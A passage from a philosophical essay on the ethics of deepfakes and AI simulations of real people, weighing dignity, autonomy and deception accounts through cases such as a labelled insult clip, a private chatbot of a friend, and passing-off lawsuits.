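Goodyear mostly describes what happens to victims once other people see a deepfake. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, look for wrongs that don't depend on anyone believing it. They call one of these virtual domination, and their argument starts from pornography:

1. Feminists disagree about whether pornography always treats women as objects. Those who think it needn't do so emphasise the choices of the women who perform in it.
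2. That defence isn't available for deepfake pornography, because neither the woman whose face appears nor the woman whose body appears has agreed to it.
3. The figure on the screen has no will of its own. Users of early forums ordered particular actresses in particular acts as casually as people order pizza toppings.
4. Yet the users don't want just any figure. They ask for a certain celebrity, or for an acquaintance or former girlfriend, which suggests that they want power over her in particular.
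5. So the maker turns a real woman into a toy, which is an extreme form of sexual objectification.

A critic can rightly object that the maker has power over a picture and none over the woman, who may be at work and know nothing about it. The fourth step partly answers this objection. If users wanted only a picture, an invented woman would do just as well. They want to see this woman obey, and her actual refusal may be part of the attraction. Rini and Cohen have shown that the maker holds her in contempt and acts on it. He less clearly dominates her, since domination normally requires some power over what happens to the other person. He gains some of that power when he shares the video, because he can affect how her colleagues see her.

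The argument extends beyond sex, since someone could make a replica of a former boss grovel and enjoy it for much the same reason. It doesn't apply to every replica, though. The man in the Restored Voice controls a copy of himself, and a daughter who wants to hear her father's voice again needn't want him to obey her.

### Having to answer for words you never said

According to a political legend, probably false, Lyndon Johnson told an aide to spread a rumour that his opponent had sex with pigs. The aide objected that nobody would believe it. Johnson replied that he just wanted to make the man deny it. Rini and Cohen imagine a modern version with a deepfake video. Most people realise that the video is fake, but comedians joke about it and interviewers hint at it until the politician has to hold a press conference to deny having sex with a pig.

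Rini and Cohen argue that even if everyone accepts his denial, he has still suffered what they call illocutionary harm. An illocutionary act is something a person does in saying something, such as promising, confessing or denying, and the harm is being illegitimately compelled to perform one. They compare him to citizens whom Mao's government forced to write confessions of political failings, and to innocent suspects whom the police pressure into confessing. The philosopher Rachel McKinney, on whom they draw, distinguishes the wrong of extracting such a confession, which overrides the person's ability to speak voluntarily, from the further wrong of using it to justify punishing an innocent person.

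Deepfakes can cause both wrongs. In 2016 someone removed one word from a video of Jakarta's governor, known as Ahok, which made him seem to criticise the Koran. People believed the fake, and he lost his office and went to prison for blasphemy. The politician in the pig video suffers only the second wrong.

Rini and Cohen claim that a fake can do this even if what it says is true. In 2001 a tabloid published photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend. She wasn't ready to talk about her sexuality and refused to deny it, so she avoided reporters for several years. Rini and Cohen imagine that someone had instead released a deepfake of her announcing that she was a proud lesbian. If she had stayed silent, people would have taken the announcement as hers, so she would have had to confirm or deny it. Similarly, if Ruth's chatbot correctly told her brother that she had never forgiven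 him, Ruth would have to lie to him or start a conversation she had avoided for years.

This argument depends mostly on the word "illegitimately". Journalists routinely compel ministers to answer questions, and a good satirical sketch may force a minister to explain a policy. Rini and Cohen need some account of which pressures are legitimate before they can say who has suffered illocutionary harm. In clear cases this is easy, because the politician has done nothing that calls for an explanation. But because that account has to come first, illocutionary harm can't settle whether an imitation was wrong in a disputed case.

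Rini and Cohen also describe a more speculative danger, panoptic gaslighting, in which the victim is also the intended audience. In one experiment, people who saw faked video of themselves cheating in a gambling game signed false confessions, and many invented reasons why they might have done it. Rini and Cohen imagine an abuser who keeps posting slightly altered videos of last night's party until the victim stops trusting her memory. They suggest she could lose her connection to her past self, since some theories hold that personal identity depends on memory. That seems too strong, because doubting a memory isn't the same as losing it. But someone who can't trust her memory can hardly dispute other people's accounts of what she did, so the abuse would undermine her self-respect as well as deceive her.

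### Flattery, vagueness and ridicule

Many imitations degrade nobody, which is a problem for the dignity account. Roberson's portrait was attractive, and a clone of a singer's voice may sing beautifully. Bloustein would answer that using people for commerce degrades them even if it makes them look good. That is plausible for Tom Waits, who despised commercials, but less so for a singer who has already advertised several products.

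It seems better to concede that flattering and trivial imitations usually don't injure dignity than to argue, following Kant, that the copier uses the singer merely as a means. Using someone "merely" as a means is usually explained as treating her in a way she hasn't agreed to, or couldn't agree to. The complaint is then about her missing consent, which is the autonomy account's explanation. If such imitations wrong anyone, they do so for a reason other than injury to dignity.

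The Private Companion is a less clear case. The user may admire Ruth, and the chatbot need not say anything that humiliates her. But it never gets bored or ends the friendship, so the user has a version of Ruth's company without having to treat her as someone who could refuse it. Some people will find that demeaning, while others will think it's no worse than rereading her letters.

Another objection is that dignity is too vague to base rules on. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called it "a useless concept" in 2003, arguing that in medical ethics it adds nothing to respect for persons and their autonomy. Goodyear concedes that the term is murky, and cites a study that found the word used in more than 900 US Supreme Court opinions, with many different meanings.

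Vague standards can work if courts build up examples, as they have with "reasonable care", and German judges have had seventy years to do this. The more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as degrading. Goodyear ties dignity to representations that violate society's norms and would shame the person. Suppose someone makes a fake video of a man kissing another man. Where most people are prejudiced against gay men, the video may humiliate him badly. If a court calls the video degrading, it seems to endorse the prejudice, but if it doesn't, it leaves him unprotected.

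The solution is to look at what the maker is doing. Someone who posts the video so that a prejudiced audience will despise the man is trying to lower his standing, and a judge can condemn this without agreeing that the kiss is shameful. This approach doesn't give a precise rule, but it distinguishes that video from an affectionate joke between friends that uses the same picture.

The remaining objection is that a right to dignity protects the wrong people. Rulers have long favored laws against insult, and satire of the powerful is often meant to humiliate. In the 1980s a German magazine published cartoons of Franz Josef Strauss, the premier of Bavaria, as a pig copulating with another pig dressed in judge's robes. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1987 that artistic freedom didn't protect the cartoons because they attacked the core of his dignity. The following year, the US Supreme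 Court protected *Hustler*'s equally crude parody of Jerry Falwell.

If dignity means equal standing, most political satire does not threaten it. A minister has more power than the audience, and a comic speech that exaggerates the minister's evasions brings the minister down to everyone else's level, not below it. The Strauss cartoons are a harder case, because they were obscene but also made a point about his relationship with the courts. The American result seems safer, since a politician who can decide which insults go too far will probably choose the effective ones. A defender of dignity can accept this and still think the cartoonist wronged Strauss, because not every wrong should be illegal.

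### The Labelled Insult

Suppose the victim is Marta, a receptionist at a dental surgery. A patient angry about a cancelled appointment posts a clip in which Marta's cloned voice and face say that she is stupid and repulsive and deserves everyone's contempt. The clip is visibly labelled as AI-generated, and everyone who watches it understands this.

The label rules out the most familiar complaints, defamation and false light. Both require falsehood, and nobody thinks Marta said or believes these things. Her reputation may still suffer slightly. Goodyear cites research suggesting that viewers can come to associate a person with a fake even when they don't trust it. But she would have a complaint even if no viewer made that association.

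Marta complains that the patient has used her own face and voice to degrade her. Writing that she was stupid would also have been an insult, but in the clip she appears to join in insulting herself. Mao's officials made people denounce themselves when they could simply have accused them, and part of the cruelty was that the words came out of the victims' own mouths. The patient has staged a similar scene with Marta in it. He hasn't forced her to speak, so this isn't illocutionary harm in Rini and Cohen's sense, and the clip's label spares her from having to deny anything. But if patients keep mentioning the clip at the desk, she will have to talk about it.

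Stampe, the Danish minister, has had a milder version of this experience. Someone turned a photograph she had taken of herself into a video in which she seemed to speak. She told B.T. that even if the video ended with a satire notice, she found it a serious violation to see her own body and face manipulated. She also worried that people might take the video for real, so her objection wasn't only about dignity. Bosher reports a similar view from the scholars Jacobsen and Simpson, who argue that how pornographic deepfakes present women matters more than whether the videos pass as real.

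The patient owes Marta an apology because he invited an audience to enjoy treating her as contemptible. He would owe it even if she were unusually thick-skinned and laughed at the clip. A sceptic may say that the law can't protect everyone from hurt feelings, but Marta's feelings are a response to that wrong. The defence of satire doesn't help him either, since Marta holds no public office.

Marta would have a good case under the Danish bill, since the clip is realistic and she didn't agree to it. The patient could call it satire, and Stampe expects courts to decide when that is just an excuse. In California, Goodyear's reading of "advantage" would let Marta sue over an act of revenge that earned the patient nothing. Taking the clip down and apologising would partly repair the wrong, but a licence fee or a larger label would not.

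If the patient had made the replica read out the surgery's opening hours, with the same label, Marta might find it creepy, but it would be hard to say that he had degraded her. The insult injures her dignity, and the imitation makes it worse. Suppose instead that he makes the original clip but never posts it, and watches it alone every evening. Nobody else sees her humiliated and she never finds out, so she has little to complain about on grounds of humiliation. He still treats her as something to degrade for his own pleasure, but so does a man who only imagines the scene. The philosopher Carl Öhman has asked why making a private deepfake should be any worse than imagining it.

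## Imitation as a breach of autonomy

One answer to Öhman is that Marta should have a say in what people make out of her face and voice, but not in what the patient imagines. On the autonomy account, copying someone without her permission overrides that say, so it can wrong her even if she loses nothing and nobody is degraded or fooled. Versions of the account differ over what people are entitled to decide about themselves. It might be what they stand for, how others know them, or whether anyone may use their identity to produce a performance at all. Only the last clearly gives Marta a complaint about a clip that nobody else will ever see.

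### What you stand for

The legal scholar Mark McKenna argued in 2005 that publicity law was wrong to focus on economic value. He pointed out that the companies and products people choose to be associated with reflect their values. An advertiser who uses someone's identity without permission interferes with her ability to express those values, and she alone bears the consequences. McKenna thought that everyone has this interest, famous or not, and that it is the only one publicity law should protect.

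This explains why payment wouldn't satisfy the singer in the Advert. Anyone who took the Frito-Lay jingle for Tom Waits would have concluded that he had given up his principle against doing commercials. Paying him afterwards would only have strengthened that impression.

Haemmerli (1999), in *Whose Who?*, defends a right that doesn't depend on what the audience concludes. Suppose a car company finds out that Eddie Murphy drives one of its models, and prints a truthful advert showing him at the wheel. A law professor she quotes thought that Murphy's only real objection would be that he wanted to charge for it. Haemmerli replies that he might be planning to change brands, or dislike the advert, or simply not wish to appear. She thinks the choice should be his because he is a human being, and she argues for this from Kant:

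1. Everyone has an innate right to freedom, which means being one's own master.
2. It would restrict freedom pointlessly if there were usable things that nobody could own, so people can own any object they are able to use.
3. A person's picture or recorded voice is an object of this kind, since it exists apart from the person.
4. The person it comes from has the earliest and closest connection to it, so she has the best claim to own it.
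5. Using what someone owns without her consent infringes her freedom.
6. So using her picture or voice without her consent infringes her freedom.

Haemmerli argues for a property right but does not base it on labour, so people who have done nothing to earn it have the same right as film stars. She also thinks that a right based on freedom deserves more weight against free speech than a claim to advertising fees would, though she accepts limits such as fair use.

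The argument has trouble with the fifth step. Someone who copies your picture leaves you free to use your face however you like, whereas someone who takes an apple out of your hand stops you from eating it. Haemmerli recognizes this and replies that a right over something intangible would be meaningless if it didn't exclude other people. Her reply explains what owning an image would have to involve, but not why we should think anyone owns one. Her example of an owner who could be hurt by sharing is a person who lives on royalties, which is the kind of economic reason she wanted to do without.

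Still, her examples show what an autonomy account can add to a dignity account. In 1999 she imagined someone making a secretly homophobic actor appear to host a telethon for gay men's health. The broadcast would make him look generous and might raise a lot of money. He could hardly call it degrading without endorsing his own prejudice, but he could object that he hadn't agreed to it.

Nobody can completely control what they stand for. A politician may hope to stand for honesty, but voters are free to decide that she stands for evasion. So a right of self-definition can't forbid other people to change what someone's identity means. At most, it can forbid them to do so by making it seem that the person chose something they didn't, as the snack company does. This right gives Ruth no complaint about the Private Companion, because the chatbot doesn't publicly associate her with anything.

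### How other people know you

Someone who makes a deepfake passes off their own invention as another person's act, which is the reverse of ordinary plagiarism. In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, De Ruiter (2021) calls this digital persona plagiarism, adapting a term from Diakopoulos and Johnson.

De Ruiter thinks Kant explains part of what is wrong with deepfaking people against their will, since the maker uses them for his own ends. But Kant identified a person mainly with her will and reason, which leaves it unclear why a face should matter so much. De Ruiter therefore adds the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's view that people are their bodies rather than having them. Others know us through our faces and voices, and we find it hard to dissociate ourselves from a moving picture of our own face. A woman named Kate, who found herself in a deepfake sex video, described desperately wanting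 to say "That's not me!"

De Ruiter derives from this a right to digital self-representation. The right forbids others to manipulate realistic digital versions of people's faces or voices to show them in ways they would object to, but it doesn't let people dictate everything that others publish about them. She considers deepfakes morally suspect but not wrong in themselves, and judges each by whether the person portrayed would object, whether it deceives viewers, and what the maker intended.

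Guessing that someone would not object is different from asking her. Suppose a colleague clones Marta's voice for a birthday message, correctly guessing that she would have laughed and agreed. By de Ruiter's standard, he has probably done nothing wrong. But a neighbour who walks into your house should have knocked, even if he correctly guessed that you would have let him in. Likewise, if people's authority over their own voices matters for its own sake, Marta's colleague should have asked her, though she is unlikely to hold it against him.

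In 2023, the philosophers Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins proposed a related right not to have others tamper with one's social identity. They base it on people's interest in autonomy over their relationships. A manager may be strict with her staff and silly with her sister, and she keeps these relationships different partly by choosing what each person sees of her. Someone who circulates a fake video of her changes how they all see her, and so makes some of those choices for her. Story and Jenkins think realistic video is especially worrying because it's hard to doubt. They consider some fakes harmless, such as one that put Jim Carrey's face on Tobey Maguire's in an uneventful scene from *Spider-Man*, because it has no social significance.

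Story and Jenkins hold that tampering has to be intentional. A man who makes a deepfake for himself may then treat the woman in it differently, but he needn't intend to change her social identity, and the same is true of a man who fantasises about her. They conclude that making and watching a deepfake in private is worrying but may not be wrong in itself.

### Kirkpatrick's argument

Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, disagrees. He holds that deepfakes are wrong partly because they violate people's interest in having authority over who does what with their image and other identifying features. He calls the violation "algorithmic conscription", meaning that someone uses software to make a person's identity perform acts that she never willed. His argument goes roughly like this:

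1. It's possible to wrong people without harming them, as the man who reads a book in your kitchen while you are away does.
2. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a person without her permission wrongs her, even if nobody else could ever find out about it.
3. Harm, sexism, tampering with social identity and invasion of privacy don't fully explain this wrong.
4. A deepfake can also wrong someone if everything it shows about her is accurate and already public.
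5. The best explanation of both wrongs is that the maker has taken over the person's authority to decide what performances her identity produces.
6. So violating that authority is wrong in itself, whatever else follows from it.

The first premise draws on a theory by the philosopher David Owens. You have an interest in people liking you, because it's good for you, but they don't wrong you by not liking you. Kirkpatrick, following Owens, calls this a non-normative interest, because you have it whether or not anyone owes you anything. A normative interest is an interest in rights and duties themselves. Suppose a friend promises not to photograph you, then secretly does. You never find out, and the picture does no damage. Owens would say that the promise gave you the power to decide whether a photograph would wrong you, and that having such powers is good for you in itself. A sceptic will ask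 what the power is good for if nothing else you care about depends on it. Perhaps the best reply is that many people who would let almost anyone into their house still want the decision to be theirs.

The second premise comes from Öhman's 2020 paper, which imagines a woman who has put pictures of herself online and a man who uses them to make a pornographic deepfake. The technology guarantees that she can never find out and that nobody else can ever see or hear of it. Öhman claimed that most people would still think the man was doing something wrong, and found this puzzling because most people don't condemn sexual fantasies. His solution was that deepfake pornography belongs to a wider system that degrades women, so we miss its significance if we look only at one man and one file.

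Kirkpatrick answers Öhman by changing the victim to a rich, white, heterosexual man, who he thinks would also have a complaint. At most this shows that sexism isn't the whole explanation, which Öhman needn't deny. Kirkpatrick's argument against explaining the wrong by harm or social identity is stronger, since by stipulation the deepfake never affects the woman's life or reaches anybody she knows. His argument against the privacy explanation is weaker. He doubts that the maker of a deepfake always gains the advantage that the appropriation tort requires, but Goodyear counts sexual gratification as an advantage, and the man in Öhman's case gets that.

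For the fourth premise, Kirkpatrick imagines a pornographic actor who agreed to perform in a scene that is now widely available. Someone hires a body double to re-enact it frame by frame and uses software to put the actor's face on the double. Viewers learn nothing false about the actor and nothing they couldn't have learned from the original. So Story and Jenkins's concern about social identity doesn't seem to apply, yet Kirkpatrick thinks the maker has wronged the actor.

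Kirkpatrick supports this with the example of a forged cheque. A owes B £50 and intends to pay. Before A does, B steals the chequebook, forges A's signature on a cheque for exactly £50, and cashes it. B gets only what A owed him, but he has wronged A. Kirkpatrick thinks B would have wronged A even if B had died on the way to the bank. It was up to A to authorise the payment. Likewise, it was up to the actor to authorise the performance, even though it matches one the actor really gave.

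Neither example isolates authority well enough for Kirkpatrick's argument. The re-created scene competes with the original, so the actor may be losing money, and a property theorist could object to it on that ground. B stole a chequebook, which is wrong whatever he wrote in it. Banks also treat a signature on a cheque as an instruction to move money. If B had copied A's signature just as well on a napkin and thrown it away, it's doubtful that he would have wronged A. The cheque example shows that it's wrong to act in someone's name without authority, but not that every private copy does that.

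### Why a label doesn't cure the wrong

A clear label could keep an imitation from deceiving its audience, but on Kirkpatrick's view the imitation would still wrong the person, because the maker has used their identity without permission. He compares labelling it to admitting to a forgery, which doesn't make the forgery permissible.

This gives Marta a complaint that the dignity account couldn't. If the patient had made her replica read out the surgery's opening hours under a clear label, he wouldn't have degraded her, but he would still have used her face and voice in a way she hadn't agreed to. The daughter in the Emergency Call likewise has a complaint separate from her parent's, because the fraudster used her voice for a plea she never made. The man in the Restored Voice, by contrast, has given full permission.

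But Kirkpatrick bases people's authority on an interest in authorship, which he describes as being the sole origin of the actions and performances "attributed to our identity". If everyone who watches a labelled clip knows that Marta didn't perform in it, it's less obvious that anyone has attributed anything to her. He replies that the maker can misattribute agency without deceiving anyone about the facts. That could be true of a clip in which Marta seems to speak, since a viewer who knows it's fake still sees her saying the words. But a newspaper cartoon also shows a politician saying the words in the speech bubble, and Kirkpatrick doesn't want to forbid cartoons.

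### Depiction and simulation

Kirkpatrick considers four uses of people's images that seem not to need permission. A customer shows a hairdresser a photograph of a stranger whose haircut she wants. A hobbyist paints a realistic portrait of a celebrity from a photograph. An animator draws a crude caricature of a politician in embarrassing situations. Someone looks at a yearbook picture and has a sexual fantasy.

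He sets the fantasy aside because authority interests govern only conduct that shared rules can regulate, which excludes private thoughts. He calls the other three depiction. The painter interprets the celebrity through her own skill and perception, so the picture is her act and doesn't purport to be the celebrity's. Deepfakes are simulation. Software generates a new performance from the person's biometric data, meaning measurable bodily features such as the shape of a face or the sound of a voice.

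This distinction combines how someone made a thing with what they present it as, but the two can vary independently. An animator might study photographs of Marta for a year and build a perfect moving likeness of her by hand. No algorithm has processed her features, and every detail has passed through the animator's own perception. Yet if the animator makes this likeness confess to a theft, Marta has the same complaint as if a phone app had done it in a minute. An app that turns a photograph of a minister into a wobbly cartoon does process the minister's face, but nobody would call the cartoon a performance by the minister. Whether the maker used an algorithm seems to matter less than what the maker presents the result as.

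Cases of human mimicry support the same conclusion. Ula Hedwig used her own voice and skill to sing like Bette Midler in an advert. Midler complained that the advert presented the singing as hers, which it would also have done if a clone had sung the same notes. If the method is what counts, Hedwig only depicted Midler while a clone would have conscripted her, but that distinction would hardly have comforted Midler. An announced impression of Midler wrongs nobody, however good it is, because everyone attributes the performance to the mimic. But a mimic who phones Ruth's brother and pretends to be Ruth does wrong her, even without a computer.

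Mimicry by software still differs from a comedian's impression of a minister, where the audience can see that the jokes are the comedian's. When Ruth's chatbot writes "I never liked your husband", the user is likely to attribute the remark to Ruth because there is nobody else to attribute it to. A label reading "AI-generated" doesn't entirely fix this, because it explains how the remark was produced without giving it another author.

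In a 2018 video, Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump, and then the screen splits to show the comedian Jordan Peele speaking the words while Obama's face follows his lips. Peele uses the video to warn viewers to be careful what they trust. If Obama didn't agree to it, Kirkpatrick's view seems to imply that Peele wronged him to some extent, since the software had already used his face. But once viewers can see Peele speaking, it's hard to see what complaint Obama could have that wouldn't also apply to an ordinary impression. The video is a better example of satire and teaching than of conscription.

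### Can a chatbot conscript someone?

Kirkpatrick's right concerns biometric identity, which doesn't obviously include prose style, although software can sometimes identify an author by it. Someone could extend the right by arguing that a model trained on a novelist's books has processed her words just as a voice cloner processes recordings, which would make The Novelist's Manner a case of conscription. But it's hard to believe that sentences from a model would wrong the novelist if the same sentences from a student who had read all her books would not.

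We can avoid this problem by asking whether the story is presented as the novelist's own. The user doesn't present it that way, so it takes over none of her authority. A chatbot that speaks as the novelist when it answers readers' questions does take over some, even if its prose is too clumsy to fool a critic.

Young (2026), in *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, proposes a right that covers cases like this chatbot. Young starts from an episode of *Star Trek* in which an engineer, Geordi La Forge, asks the ship's computer to simulate Leah Brahms, an expert whose professional records he is entitled to consult, to help with a technical problem. The computer fills in a personality, and he becomes attached to it. When the real Brahms visits in a later episode, she doesn't behave as he expects, and she is angry when she discovers the simulation. Young writes that "Permission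 to know is not permission to instantiate," meaning that La Forge's right to read her work did not entitle him to simulate her.

Young distinguishes simulating a person from the more familiar practices of watching her, which lets others observe her, and profiling her, which lets them infer things about her. A simulation lets them interact with a stand-in for her, on terms she had no part in setting. Young calls this relational access, and thinks people have a presumptive claim against others creating it without their authorisation. The stand-in needs no face or voice, so a user who asks a general-purpose language model to answer as a particular living person may create one, even if it lasts for only one conversation.

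A person's claim against being simulated is presumptive, so good reasons such as satire, education or therapy can defeat it. The claim is stronger if the simulation uses the person's name, history and distinctive habits, and stronger still if the user keeps the simulation, shares it or sells access to it. It is much weaker if a character is only loosely inspired by the person.

### Private use

Kirkpatrick's argument depends heavily on Öhman's case, and he admits that people disagree about it. Almost everyone thinks that a man who rapes an unconscious woman seriously wrongs her, even if she is uninjured and never finds out, but people agree less about private deepfakes. Kirkpatrick calls this "a genuine intuition stalemate" and offers his account to those who already think the maker does wrong, as an explanation of why. The philosopher Claire Benn also thinks that using anyone's likeness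 in pornography, even AI-generated pornography, requires permission (as reported by Stone in *Claire Benn on Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*), but Story and Jenkins are less sure.

People who condemn the man in Öhman's case may doubt that the file will stay private, and may be reacting to that risk rather than to a breach of authority. Story and Jenkins suggest that perfect security would require something like an offline computer in a bunker, and point out that deepfake apps probably come with a share button. On this view, the risk would justify a rule against making such files, as the sceptic about harmless trespass says it justifies rules against trespass.

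The sexual content probably matters too. If the man had made an equally secret video of the woman watering her plants, many people would find it odd but hesitate to say that he had wronged her, though he would have used her identity without permission there too. Kirkpatrick could reply that a stranger who walks across your lawn and one who lies down in your bed both trespass, but the second does something much worse because people have more reason to want authority over their beds. That reply is fair, but it means that authority alone explains only a small part of what seems wrong in Öhman's case, and sceptics find that part the easiest to deny.

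Kirkpatrick and Young both emphasise that a deepfake or simulation, unlike an imagined scene, exists outside its maker's mind. But so does a diary, and if a man writes an imaginary conversation with a colleague in his diary and locks it in a drawer, few people would say that she has a claim over the page. Kirkpatrick would presumably call the diary depiction, but he needs a reason to think the difference matters when there is no audience.

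There is such a reason for chatbots. The diary contains only what its writer put there, and he knows that he made up her replies. A chatbot gives answers that its user didn't think of, in the first person and in somebody's name, and the user can learn from them, argue with them or feel hurt by them. So even in private, the user may attribute the words to the person copied. A silent deepfake whose maker controls every detail is closer to the diary. The case for a bare wrong is therefore arguably stronger for Ruth's chatbot than for the plant-watering video, even though Kirkpatrick's theory is about faces and voices.

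### The Private Companion

Ruth's chatbot isn't sexual, and suppose it isn't unkind about her either. But its user knows Ruth, whereas the man in Öhman's case doesn't know the person copied. Ruth therefore has an interest that Öhman's case excludes, because the user is one of the people among whom she has a social identity. Over ten years she has decided how much to tell this acquaintance and how close to let the friendship become. The chatbot isn't bound by those decisions. It will discuss her marriage at two in the morning if the user asks, and when it invents an answer, the user may believe it. The next time they meet, the user may be warmer than Ruth expects, or resent her for something she never said, much as La Forge expected Brahms to be someone she wasn't. Young cites research in which people considering the prospect of AI clones expected both false impressions and changed relationships.

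By Story and Jenkins's definition, the user hasn't tampered with anything, because they didn't aim to change Ruth's social identity. But if people have an interest in autonomy over their relationships, others can damage that interest carelessly as well as deliberately. Even someone who rejects bare wronging can accept this as a reason for the user to be careful with the chatbot, and perhaps not to build it. However, the reason depends on how the user reacts. If the user treats the chatbot as a toy and soon forgets its answers, it doesn't affect Ruth's friendship.

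If the user does that, whether Ruth still has a complaint depends on whether she has authority over the chatbot's existence. Young considers someone who makes a highly specific simulation of another person, talks to it once and immediately deletes it. Young concludes that the simulated person may have a claim, but a very weak one that other interests can easily outweigh. Ruth's claim is stronger because the chatbot has her name and her jokes, and the user has kept it to talk to again.

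Ruth sent the messages willingly, and the user is free to reread them, quote them back to her or imagine what she would say next. But she sent them as her half of a conversation, in which she could always decide not to reply. The user has turned them into something that replies in her name whether or not she would have. Ruth can still stay silent herself, but she no longer decides whether anything speaks for her, even if only the user hears it.

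The user seems to commit a small pro tanto wrong against Ruth. If the user confessed after twenty years, she might be flattered or appalled, and either way she could fairly say, "You could have asked." A sceptic can answer that she is reacting to the discovery, or to what it reveals about the friendship, and neither Kirkpatrick's argument nor Young's rules this out.

Because the wrong is small, a modest reason can outweigh it. If the user wants to practise a difficult apology to Ruth and deletes the chatbot that evening, objecting would be fussy. Loneliness may be a good enough reason for a while, but it's a poorer one for keeping the chatbot for years and consulting it about Ruth's marriage. Making it flirt would be much worse, since people have every reason to want authority over that. If Ruth had once said she would hate anyone doing this to her, the user would be overriding a refusal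 and could no longer claim to have guessed that she wouldn't mind.

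## Imitation as deception

On the deception account, copying someone's voice, manner or persona is wrong when, and because, it misleads people. A copy that leaves nobody with a false belief wrongs nobody, even if the person copied dislikes it. The user who built the chatbot of Ruth knows that Ruth isn't writing its replies, which counts strongly in the user's favour on this account.

In the Advert, listeners will think the singer recorded it herself, which is deception about authenticity. If the snack company disclosed in a caption that the voice was artificial, listeners might still think she had licensed it, which would be deception about authorisation.

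Either mistake can wrong both the listeners, who may buy the crisps because of it, and the singer, whose recommendation carries weight because her fans trust her. The company has used that trust without her permission, and if the crisps are stale, some fans will trust her less. Compensating either the customers or the singer wouldn't repair the harm to the other.

### Passing off and false endorsement

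In English law, a trader commits passing off by misrepresenting his goods as someone else's, or as approved by someone else, and so damaging that person's goodwill with customers. In 2002 the racing driver Eddie Irvine won a passing-off case against a radio station. The station had replaced the mobile phone in a photograph of him with a radio, so that he appeared to be listening to its programmes, and had sent the picture to advertisers.

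In 2013 Rihanna won a case against the clothes shop Topshop, which had printed a genuine photograph of her on a T-shirt with the photographer's permission but not hers. English law gives celebrities no general right over their image. But Topshop had publicised its connections with her before, and the judge thought many customers would buy the shirt in the false belief that she had approved it.

American law has a similar claim, false endorsement, which Tom Waits used successfully against Frito-Lay. The right of publicity goes much further. Dogan and Lemley, in *What the Right of Publicity Can Learn from Trademark Law* (2006), complained that it had grown to cover virtually any reference to a person that makes money for someone else. They wanted courts to model it on trademark law, which mainly stops businesses from confusing customers about who made or approved a product.

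Lemley (2019) defended this proposal in *Privacy, Property, and Publicity*, a review of Jennifer Rothman's book on the right of publicity. Rothman wanted the right to return to its origins in privacy and to protect liberty and dignity. Lemley agreed with most of the limits she proposed but thought they didn't follow from her theory. People often suffer injuries to their dignity that a free society should allow, as when someone posts a video of a police officer killing a man. Early law protecting dignity also restricted free speech. In 1899 California made it a crime to publish most people's portraits in a newspaper or book without their written consent, a law it repealed in 1915.

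Lemley argues that a right against confusion would have sensible limits, since trademark law already allows parody, criticism and comparative advertising as long as they don't mislead customers. He illustrates this with two rulings about football video games. On the same day, the same Ninth Circuit judges ruled for the college player Sam Keller and against Jim Brown, a retired professional who appeared in another game from the same company, Electronic Arts. Keller didn't have to show that anyone was confused, but Brown had brought a trademark claim, and nobody would assume that he endorsed a game merely because he was one of thousands of players in it.

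Lemley thinks the court was wrong about Keller because giving thousands of athletes a veto was unworkable, and Electronic Arts stopped making college football games. But the series returned in 2024 with players who had agreed to appear and were paid, so getting their consent was possible.

Trademark law may also be a less reliable model than it looks. Lemley concedes that courts sometimes protect famous trademarks when nobody is confused. In *What Trademark Law Is Learning from the Right of Publicity*, Beebe (2019) replied to the original proposal by saying that, regrettably, the right of publicity was influencing trademark law instead. A more basic limitation is that the proposal concerns products. It gives the singer in the Advert all she needs but doesn't help Marta, the receptionist in the Labelled Insult, because the patient who cloned her wasn't selling anything.

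### Who is dishonest?

Confusion can happen by accident, so it doesn't prove that anyone has behaved badly. Flattery and Miller (2024), in *Deepfakes and Dishonesty*, ask which of the people involved in a deepfake are dishonest. They define dishonesty as intentionally distorting the facts as you see them, in a context where you understand that people expect facts. This covers lying, misleading, and what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshitting, which is trying to influence people without caring whether what you say is true.

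Flattery gives an example in *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* (Blog of the APA, 2025). Doug dislikes a politician called Ethel. He finds a video of a racist internet personality laughing at offensive jokes with another woman, replaces that woman's face with Ethel's, and posts the result. Hank believes it and shares it in disgust.

Doug is dishonest about more than the laughter. He also misrepresents Ethel as having met the man and agreed to be filmed with him. Hank misleads his followers too, but he isn't dishonest, because he thinks the video is real. If he had suspected it was fake and shared it anyway because it suited his politics, he would have been bullshitting. Merely watching the video isn't dishonest. Flattery and Miller are less sure about someone who makes a deepfake and never intends to show it to anyone, but they lean towards saying he isn't dishonest either, since he doesn't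 misrepresent the facts to anyone.

The deception account can't be only about dishonesty. Suppose Hank shares a fake video of Ethel with his followers, believing it is real. Whatever his motives, his followers now believe something false about Ethel, and she has lost some of their trust. If he could easily have checked the video, Ethel and his followers could reasonably blame him for carelessness.

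An imitation made with good intentions can still be dishonest. Malaria No More UK made an advert in which David Beckham appears to appeal for action in nine languages, although he had spoken only English. Flattery and Miller accept that the message about malaria was true and important, but they consider the advert partly dishonest because it misrepresented what Beckham had said and could say. In 2023, New York's mayor Eric Adams used a clone of his own voice to send voters recorded calls in their native languages. Adams wasn't wronged, since he chose to do this, but a voter who thought he had learned Mandarin to talk to her might reasonably have felt cheated.

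Taken literally, the definition applies to some innocent people. When the man in the Restored Voice telephones a stranger, she will probably assume that he is speaking aloud. He knows this and may not correct her. But he chose the words and means them, and how he produces the sound doesn't matter to her. The deception account is more plausible if it counts only false beliefs that matter to the people who hold them or affect what they think of the person copied.

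### What fakes do to everyone else

A fake may also harm people who never see it. The philosopher Regina Rini argued in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that recordings help keep people honest. A video can settle a disagreement between two witnesses, and people are more careful about lying when somebody may have recorded them. Rini thinks recordings can do this because believing what you see in a video is more like seeing than like taking someone's word. Once deepfakes are common, you have to trust whoever made the video, so it is no longer an independent check on what people say.

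Habgood-Coote, in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, doubts that recordings ever worked this way. He argues that we have always depended on photographers and editors to follow certain norms, and that they have often broken them. In 1871, after the fall of the Paris Commune, Eugène Appert sold pictures of its atrocities, made by posing actors and pasting the revolutionaries' heads onto them. Film-makers used toy boats to fake naval battles of the Spanish-American War. When William Mumler was selling photographs of ghosts in the 1860s, a New York newspaper asked who could ever trust a photograph again.

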